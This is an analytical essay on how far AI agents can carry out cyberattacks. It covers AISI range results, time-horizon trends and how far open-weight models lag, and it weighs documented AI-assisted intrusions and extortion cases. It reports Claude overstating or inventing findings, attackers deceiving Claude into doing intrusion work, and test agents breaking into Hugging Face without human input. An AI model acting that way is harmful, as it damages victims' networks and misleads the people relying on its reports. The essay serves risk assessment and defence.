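Someone who starts a CTF puzzle knows that it has a solution and usually which skill it requires. On a cyber range, an agent has to find out which machines exist, decide which are worth attacking, remember a password from one stage for use in a later one, and abandon routes that lead nowhere. Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained the change from puzzles to ranges in a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. He said puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real attackers face.

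Recovering from errors matters more as an attack gets longer. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and an agent completes each one 90% of the time on any single try. If it may try each step k times, its chance of completing the whole attack is

P = (1 − 0.1ᵏ)³²

| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | 72% |
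| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |

The agent is equally skilled in all three rows. The example assumes that it notices each failure, that a new try has a fresh chance of working, and that nobody locks it out. If so, an agent that learns to recover from its mistakes can go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, even if its scores on single puzzles hardly change.

### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

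AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test breaking in from outside.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that the model averaged 22 steps across all ten, which means the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTFs, so it was much more reliable on single hard puzzles than on a long attack.

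Mythos Preview at first failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. This was weak evidence that such equipment is safe from AI, because the model got stuck among the ordinary computers it had to pass through first. A later version was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it finished The Last Ones in six of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results, and also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The first published figure for GPT-5.5 was two in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

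Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even the later Mythos Preview's increase from three successes to six could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The later version did better on both ranges, which makes a real improvement more likely. A single complete run is still enough to show that a model can carry an attack from a foothold to full control.

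How far a model gets also depends on how long it may keep working. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. In tests of earlier models, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Letting an agent run for longer takes money but no knowledge of hacking. A full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

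Newer models also got further with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them.

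### Why the time horizon stopped working

AISI tracks the longer trend with a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its self-contained hacking tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates on all the tasks to calculate the task length beyond which the model's chance of success drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

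If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown from H₀ to

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would make it almost three times as long each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would make the horizon almost six times as long each year. That estimate used few models, but leaving out any one of them moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, which measures time horizons on software engineering, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

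Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to the 12 hours of AISI's longest task would take about 26 months. Mythos Preview arrived a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed that task every time. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, so the comparison exaggerates the jump, but not by enough to explain the whole difference between six months and 26.

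AISI also lacks tasks hard enough to measure these two models' horizons precisely. To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model fails more than a fifth of the time. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If a model passes every task, its horizon is beyond the longest one, but these results don't show how far beyond.

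The token limit is one fortieth of what AISI allows on its ranges, and AISI acknowledges that results under this limit understate what models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Adding longer tasks would fix this for a while, but someone would have to build them and pay experts to spend days completing them. AISI put its effort into harder ranges instead of relying on the old tasks.

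### "Zero Energy", a network with no planted route

The Last Ones contained weaknesses that its designers had planted for the agent to find. Planted weaknesses make a range easy to score, but they leave open whether a model could break into a network whose owners had tried to secure it. AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy" to find out, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The designers worked out in advance how an attacker might get in, applied many of the usual defensive practices, and planted no attack route. The NCSC then reviewed the design.

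AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

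An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

These results are unlikely to be luck. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be improbable if the model's true success rate were below about 78%, and the older Sol never succeeded. This difference would have been hard to predict from Irregular's tests of individual skills, where Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. Irregular's tasks were not matched to AISI's range, but, much as in the 32-step example, a small difference on short tasks accompanied a large one on a long attack.

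Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This bears directly on whether an attack still needs an expert to finish it, because a script kiddie cannot repair a tool that doesn't work on the target.

AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team responded to the attacks. Despite the five months of work, a misconfiguration also gave the models a foothold that the designers had not intended.

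The misconfiguration weakens the result less than it may seem to. When nobody has planted a way in, any way in is probably someone's mistake, and real companies make plenty of those. Few of them have specialists spend five months securing a small network and then ask a government agency to review it. But the result would mean less if the mistake were peculiar to the test environment, and doesn't show that the models could have broken into the same network without it.

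The models needed no human help during the attack, but AISI's specialists had set everything up and no novice took part. A beginner would need a version of the model without its safeguards, a way to connect it to the target, and a target worth attacking. None of these requires knowing how to move through a network, the skill the NCSC had expected would still require a human.

The NCSC responded the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet, and install security updates fast. Most of that advice aims to stop attackers from gaining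 a foothold, which makes sense if a foothold has become much more likely to lead to the rest of the network.

In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027. Zero Energy removes one of the main technical reasons for believing that forecast, which was that AI could not keep a long operation going by itself. The forecast could still be right, because it was about real attacks and this was a simulation.

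### How far behind open-weight models are

Defenders' time to prepare ends when an open-weight model catches up with the leading models, because nobody can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model or withdraw it.

In July 2026 AISI estimated this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open-weight model AISI had tested. On self-contained tasks it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On The Last Ones it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going. AISI gave this result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

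DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed a larger difference between the two kinds of test. It matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking. But at the developers' list prices, a full-length run on the range cost only about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A price that low would let an attacker try an easier attack on a great many targets, though it doesn't help with an attack the model can't complete.

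These estimates came from models that did not yet match the spring's big improvement, and AISI warned that the estimates could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. That summer the US standards agency NIST published an assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it significantly weaker on The Last Ones than the most capable models. Kimi K3 could still finish such an attack, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Moonshot then released its weights.

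Moonshot launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and released its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. On one of them, "Doing Life", K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to show which model is better. Neither model finished the Zero Energy range.

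Doing Life is a small company network that follows baseline security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software that checks programs as they start, the machines have their security updates, and the designers disabled the weaker ways of logging in. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models used the same harness. AISI had to turn off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but K3.1 Pro ran exactly as Moonshot offers it and refused nothing. A novice using K3.1 Pro here would not have faced the refusals that slowed novices in RAND's trial and in the live competition.

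A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay around $140 for each success, which is less than almost any company would lose from a network takeover.

AISI thinks open-weight models are about as far behind as before, while the level of ability has risen. K3.1 Pro came out four months after the model it matched, or five counting to the release of its weights. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can solve Zero Energy would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is based on only a handful of models, and Zero Energy may be harder to catch up on, since no open-weight model has finished it yet.

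### When something fights back

Antivirus software stops programs that it recognises as malicious or that behave suspiciously. A security team can also investigate why an accountant's computer is connecting to every other machine at three in the morning, disconnect it, change the passwords stored on it, and look for whatever else the intruder touched. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had much better security than The Last Ones, but it still had nobody responding to incidents.

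Active defenders would make long attacks harder to complete because the agent could no longer retry failed steps without risk. In the earlier example, an agent with three tries at each of 32 steps completed the attack 97% of the time. Now suppose each failed try has some chance of alerting defenders, who then end the attack, while successful steps go unnoticed.

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of completing the attack |
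|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 18% |

Good defenders reduce the agent's success rate from near certainty to less than one in five, even though its skill is unchanged. A more experienced attacker might do better by making fewer mistakes or ones that are harder to detect, so expertise could matter a good deal on a monitored network even if it no longer matters on an unmonitored one.

The little evidence on how well models avoid detection is consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%, although their results on Zero Energy were as far apart as possible. Astra was much better at getting through a network but apparently no better at avoiding detection. However, Irregular did not test the models against people.

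A few published tests do include a defender that acts during the attack. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, reports that attacking agents succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time when the company's automated defender closed off connections and changed security rules as they worked. The defender stopped every attack in several configurations that the company calls "military-grade". Alias Robotics promotes its own software in the article, so it had a reason to pick favourable conditions. The wide range of success rates mostly shows that the outcome depends on the network.

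Defenders fared worse in another set of 20 experiments, in which AI agents imitating five well-known hacking groups attacked two simulated networks that other AI agents defended using monitoring software. Each of the ten attacks on the company network compromised between two and 12 machines. The defenders did not keep the attackers out, but they may have limited the damage, since two machines are far short of a whole network.

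In all these tests the defenders were software built by people who knew an attack was coming. A human team has to pick out the real alarm among many false ones and may have other work to do, but it can also take steps that an automated defender may not be allowed to take, such as disconnecting the whole company from the internet. Nobody has yet published a test in which one of the strongest 2026 models attacks a network like Zero Energy while a competent human team defends it. Until somebody does, the success rates from undefended ranges are best read as upper limits for companies that have such a team.

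GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so that team would have a chance to stop an intruder it spotted within the first few hours. But the fastest run took just over five hours, short enough to fit between one working day and the next.

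## Documented attacks and how skilled the attackers were

Researchers on a cyber range know who is directing the AI, but investigators of a real attack often don't know the attacker's name or training and have to infer their skill from the traces that remain. A case counts against the belief that a human expert must finish the job only if the attacker had little skill, the attack would once have required an expert, and there is good evidence that it worked. Most published cases don't meet all three conditions.

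Evidence of how attackers used AI comes mainly from AI developers, who can read what attackers asked their models to do, and from unprotected attacker servers that outsiders sometimes find. This evidence shows how much an attacker relied on AI, but not how much they needed to. Someone who asks a model for a program may be unable to write it, or may only want to save time.

### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

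From at least January 2025, a person in the UK sold ransomware on criminal forums, charging $400 for the basic program and $800 for a version with software for managing victims. A tool meant to hide programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Claude did the difficult programming. The seller decided what to build, kept asking for improvements and used Claude to help run the business. Anthropic concluded that the seller did not appear able to write the encryption, evade security software or fix faults alone.

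Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking developer who relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software but showed a strong understanding of how Windows works internally, so it did not treat heavy use of AI as proof of ignorance. The developer and the seller probably asked Claude different kinds of questions. But Anthropic illustrated the seller's case with forum advertisements instead of conversations, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

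Anthropic names no buyers or victims, which is a bigger gap. An advertisement on a criminal forum doesn't show that the product works or that anyone paid for it. Anthropic did analyze the software itself and found it to be capable ransomware, but a buyer would still have to break into a company and reach the machines worth encrypting.

The case is therefore evidence about one stage of an attack, weaponization, which Google's specialists had rated the most expensive on average in their survey of major attacks. Beginners could already buy ransomware from experts. If Anthropic is right about the seller, someone without that expertise could now supply it.

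The same publication describes a more damaging operation. By Anthropic's estimate, an attacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from each victim it tried to extort. Claude scouted for targets, collected passwords, moved through networks and chose which data to take. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

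Anthropic wrote that AI had broken the usual link between an attacker's skill and the complexity of an attack. But this attacker had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests that they already knew a good deal about breaking into companies. Three months later, Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that in this earlier operation "humans remained very much in the loop" and that the attacker had started with remote access that was already compromised. The first account emphasized Claude's decisions more. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the first could easily underestimate how much the person contributed.

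### Spies who kept the main decisions

The 80–90% figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated comes from the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

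Claude Code found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The human attackers chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. They also decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to keep.

| Task | Claude's time | Person's time | What the person did |
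|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

In these examples, people did roughly 3–5% of the work, measured in time. Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10–20% of the effort across the whole campaign, perhaps because that figure includes setting up each operation.

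A beginner could have approved a break-in as quickly as a spy, but the group had also built the harness. It divided each attack into small jobs, tracked progress and passed results from one job to the next. Most of the tools the harness ran were ordinary open-source security programs, so the group's technical contribution was making them work together.

People also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It probably hindered a professional team less than it would have hindered a novice, though testing whether a password works does not require expertise.

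Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks. This case doesn't test that prediction, because the attackers were well resourced and professionally coordinated. It does show how much labour AI can save skilled attackers.

Outsiders also have little evidence to check. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that the company attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence", but Anthropic did not explain publicly how it reached that conclusion. It named no victims and published no network addresses or file fingerprints for other companies to compare with their own records. However, it notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, so some people could check parts of the account privately.

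### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) gives the best-supported judgement of an attacker's skill. It describes a Russian-speaking person or small group, apparently motivated by money, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between a company's network and the internet, so its settings can help an intruder get into the network.

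Amazon's investigators found a server that the attacker had left open to the public. It held programs, stolen settings, the attacker's notes and plans written by AI. The attacker had used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and suggest what to do next inside a victim's network. In one case, they gave a model a complete map of a network they had entered and asked how to reach the machines they could not get into.

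Amazon rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. The programs worked for their immediate purpose but broke easily, and appeared to be unrevised first drafts from the AI. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but could not adapt an exploit, work out why one had failed, or find another approach when the AI's plan did not fit the network. They noted repeated failures against machines that had security updates or closed connections. When a target was well protected, they moved on to an easier one.

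These failures are better evidence of limited skill than heavy use of AI is. An expert may let a model write everything, but would probably fix a broken exploit if doing so would give them access to a valuable network.

At several organisations, the attacker still took over the system that controls employees' accounts and copied every stored password record. They also tried to reach backup servers, which ransomware gangs often do so that victims can't restore their files. Amazon does not report that the attacker encrypted anything or collected a ransom, so the attacker may not have made any money.

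However, these were very easy targets. The attacker got in where owners had exposed the login page to the internet and protected it with only a weak password. They did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Criminals have automated password guessing without AI for many years. The total of 600 also overstates the number of victims, because some organisations owned several of the firewalls.

Amazon says an operation on this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, given how many tools the attacker had and how far they got inside some networks. But nobody knows what the attacker would have achieved with only the tools already in circulation, so any estimate of how much AI helped is a guess. The case fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast quite well, because AI helped a low-skilled attacker get far but the attacker still got stuck at the hard part.

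The case Amazon described may be a weaker guide to attackers a year later. In Amazon's description, the AI mostly wrote plans and tools, and the attacker had trouble when conditions did not match the plan. An agent that runs the commands itself can detect the failure and try something else. In RAND's retest a few months later, agents did this, although on targets without active defenders.

Cases discovered through exposed servers also give a biased picture of who is attacking. For example, if there were as many novices as experts, but 20% of the novices and 2% of the experts left a server exposed, ten of every eleven exposed attackers would be novices. These cases can show that weak attackers are having some success, but not what share of attackers they make up.

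### Small groups doing the work of teams

By September 2026 Anthropic was making a much stronger claim. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." The people behind four of these operations had quite different backgrounds.

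| Attackers | What Anthropic reports about their background | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Linked to a known state-backed group | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from one of them |
| Suspected affiliates of an extortion group | Part of an established criminal collective | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company |
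| Chinese-speaking group | Included two computing students, one with an internship at a security company | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Working alone | Broke into political and media websites and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |

The first three groups are poor examples of unsophisticated attackers. The spies were professionals, the extortionists belonged to a collective with a history of large thefts, and at least one of the students was preparing for a career in offensive security. These cases do support Anthropic's narrower claim that AI has reduced the labour and tools needed for a large operation.

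A hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. Developing an exploit for a new flaw used to take an expert. If the hacktivist had little skill, this would be a case of a novice completing a difficult attack.

Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats, but does not establish what this person could do before using AI. The hacktivist built a custom scanner and a system for managing several AI agents. A novice might have done that with Claude's help, but the hacktivist may already have been an experienced programmer.

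Attackers seem to have done less themselves in the 2026 cases than in the 2025 espionage campaign, where they approved each escalation. Anthropic says they stayed involved in 2026 by choosing targets and reviewing what the agents stole. It adds that the extortionists often may not have understood the networks they were stealing from and left the details to the AI.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical, so they show what some attackers can do but not how common such attackers are. The company also sees only how its own models are used, and its estimates of how much AI helped attackers have no comparison group. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, found that their sophistication varied widely depending on what they already knew. This fits the view that expertise still gives attackers an advantage.

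The 2026 cases are more worrying because the attackers got their results with weaker models than Fable and Mythos, the Anthropic models that performed best on exploits and simulated networks. Anthropic found no hacking operation that used either model.

### A campaign that needed fewer than 100 characters

*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the case that comes closest to an attack carried out without an expert. On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried more than 1,200 websites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the engine manufacturer Cummins and the home appliance maker SharkNinja.

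Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was able to watch a hacker's AI agents at work because the hacker, like the firewall attacker, had left a control panel open to the internet. The instructions on it outlined the hacker's preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents did nearly everything else, apparently using a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. Fagerland had assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision, but he concluded that they could now carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without any.

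The timing also suggests that humans did very little of the work, because one person could not have typed the commands for so many simultaneous attacks. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so 100 of them took around 2,300 hours. Three weeks contain only about 500 hours, so an average of four or five successful attacks must have been running at once, in addition to the failed ones.

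Fagerland estimated that the AI cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 for each website the hacker tried. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, so each success cost about $50, which is cheap for a criminal who doesn't care which sites they break into.

#### How skilled was the hacker?

Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of what he saw. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters. In one case the agents found no way into a large company's main public application, so they looked for other systems connected with the company. They found one with a subtle weakness and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had control of it.

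In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, the security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026) draws what looks like the opposite conclusion from the same research. Sanabria thinks the people using these control panels had almost no technical ability. They had failed to secure their own systems, and some had told the agents little more than what they wanted to steal. They also paid for agents to work everything out from scratch, when someone who knew how to hack could have done it for less money.

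Fagerland was mostly praising the agents' methods, while Sanabria was mostly judging the people who gave the orders. If both are right, the agents supplied expertise that their users lacked.

But neither Fagerland nor Sanabria has shown that the most successful hacker, who was behind the 100 break-ins, was a novice. Fagerland found about two dozen of these installations in criminal use, and the crudest instructions seem to have come from people other than this hacker. The hacker had preferred tactics, which suggests some knowledge of the subject, and had got a system of many agents running. Sanabria also notes that attackers had equipped the agents with tools from capture-the-flag competitions, which a complete beginner might not have thought of. Leaving the control panel open was careless, but a careless hacker can still be skilled at breaking into websites.

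The operator's skill is unknown, but it may matter less than in the earlier cases. Even if the operator was an expert, they put very little expertise into each attack. Anyone could copy and reuse the 100 characters, whatever they contained. It is harder to rule out that an expert helped with the initial set-up, though the platform was free to download.

#### How solid is the evidence?

The number of break-ins comes largely from the control panel's records, which call for some caution because Claude often overstated its successes in 2025. Reuters independently identified victims from the hacker's activity and contacted them. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, Cummins was investigating one at a supplier that ran a website for it, and the other companies did not reply. These five responses show that the campaign was real, but they can't confirm the total of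 more than 100 break-ins.

In his self-published account, *Inside Cairn* (2026), Fagerland says that a considerable number of the operations he found on exposed panels appeared to be legitimate security tests. The campaign against the shops was probably not one of them, since the companies that replied treated it as an attack.

Getting into a company's website also falls far short of taking over the company. SharkNinja said the hackers had reached a separate site that held only product support information. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any.

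Sanabria objects that the targets were easy. Most of the weaknesses were basic mistakes that developers have known how to prevent for years, and even so, about 90% of the attempts failed. This limits what the campaign shows about well-defended companies. It does little to reassure everyone else, because Sanabria's main point is that easy targets have always far outnumbered the criminals with time to attack them. He describes two criminals who obtained more than 100,000 working logins in 2016 and had used only two of them by the time police arrested them. Agents that need almost no human attention could work through much more of such a list.

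If an agent can probe a site for 23 hours without anyone stopping it, the site is also more like an undefended cyber range than a company with a security team. The high success rates on ranges may therefore be a better guide to attacks on such sites than they first seem.

### From access to money

Other cases from 2026 show that AI-assisted attackers sometimes succeed in stealing money or something they can sell. Satter reports that in September the security firm Gambit documented a series of attacks by AI agents on 25 companies that led to the theft of at least 600,000 credit card records. In October, agents attacked OpenCode, an AI coding platform, continuously for 48 hours. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the hackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, with some users losing as much as $1,700.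 The published details don't show how skilled either set of attackers was.

Extortion seems to be harder to finish, because even after AI helps the hackers break in, the victim still has to agree to pay. In August, Reuters (2026) described Russian-speaking extortionists who had used an AI coding tool against seven organisations. In the logs, a hacker types terse commands and the AI supplies the technical advice, so it apparently contributed much of the expertise. Yet at least one victim was later listed on the group's website for publishing stolen data, which usually means that the victim refused to pay.

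One break-in had no human attacker. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes how agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face took days to notice.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Attacks by people using AI agents seemed to be spreading in autumn 2026. Satter reports that a series of well-publicised hacks attributed to criminals using AI had hit Japan and South Korea by mid-October. The cyber intelligence firm Bitsight said discussions of how to use autonomous agents were surging on criminal forums.

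Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that such attacks were becoming more common mainly because the tools had improved so much. Models had become better at coding, which helps them find weaknesses, and at using other software. Ji added that open-weight models may be harder to set up but cost less.

The firewall attacker used well-known methods, and the agents that Fagerland watched mostly found basic mistakes. This doesn't show that little has changed, because an attack that a security specialist knows well may be new to the person carrying it out. A novice who uses AI to do what an expert could do ten years ago has replaced the expert, at least against victims who haven't improved their defences since. A rise in familiar attacks doesn't show whether the NCSC's 2024 forecast was right, because it could come from new attackers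 or from existing ones working faster.

The evidence for the rise is mostly individual cases and experts' impressions, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The campaign against the shops suggests that a few people with agents could account for much of it. More attacks would also be little evidence of how much training the attackers had. This may matter less to the victims, since a hacker who uses an agent to find an unpatched website does the same harm with or without a background in security.

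## What attackers ask AI for and what they still do themselves

Two studies from 2026 cover far more people than the cases described so far. One examined accounts Anthropic had banned for hacking, and the other examined discussions of AI on criminal forums. Both found that people mostly wanted help with preparation or routine work. They drew different conclusions about how much the attacker's own skill matters, and neither measured how often attacks succeeded.

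### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It excluded other accounts banned for hacking in that period because they lacked enough detail to classify. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account.

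| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Collecting data from victims' machines | 55.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges and disrupting the victim | 22.5% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

With 832 accounts, chance has little effect on these percentages, but the 6.5% figure (54 accounts) doesn't show that everyone else moved through networks without AI's help. Many may never have got into a network, and some may have written tools for others. Anthropic may have banned some before they got that far, and others may have used a different company's model for the later stages.

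The figure for collecting data could mislead in the opposite direction, because it includes people who ask for a program that copies passwords, even if they never run it on a victim's machine. The typical account's count of 16 techniques could mislead in the same way. Guru and colleagues say that number might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but a single piece of malicious software can involve many techniques, so the count may reflect the program more than the person who asked for it.

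### What the risk score measures

The researchers gave each account a score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the person, including their intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 depended on how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface was, with agents scoring higher than chatbots. The last 30 depended on the actual or potential consequences.

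The score is a sum, so an account can score highly on one part even when another part is missing. Someone who has written working malware but has no known victim still gets points for the malware. The scores help Anthropic decide which accounts to investigate first, but Guru and colleagues note that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% to 56%. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If the mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.6 times as likely to catch a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, to produce the whole increase:

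(56 ÷ 44) ÷ (33 ÷ 67) ≈ 2.6

That would be a large change for one year, so detection probably explains only part of the rise. But the score also depends on what Claude can do, and Anthropic released more capable models during the year. The same person could have made the same request in both halves of the year and received a higher score the second time. That would still be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean attackers had changed.

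What people asked for did change a little. Requests for help listing the accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, and requests for automatically removing data rose by 6.2%. Requests for tool development fell by 12%, and those for phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts suggest that more people were using Claude during break-ins as well as before them, but they are modest and could partly reflect changes in what Anthropic could detect.

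### The weak link between skill and risk

Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between an account's technical skill and the rest of its risk score. Differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08). They conclude that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much AI helps an attacker. If they are right, relying on attackers' lack of expertise is risky.

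However, Claude graded the skill, using each person's prompts and use of tools. A prompt can be a poor guide to what its author knows, since an expert may type lazily and a beginner may paste in something an expert wrote. Random errors in grading make a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction is

measured correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences between people. If both reliabilities were 0.6, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about 0.47. Anthropic has not published the reliabilities, so the size of the correction is unknown.

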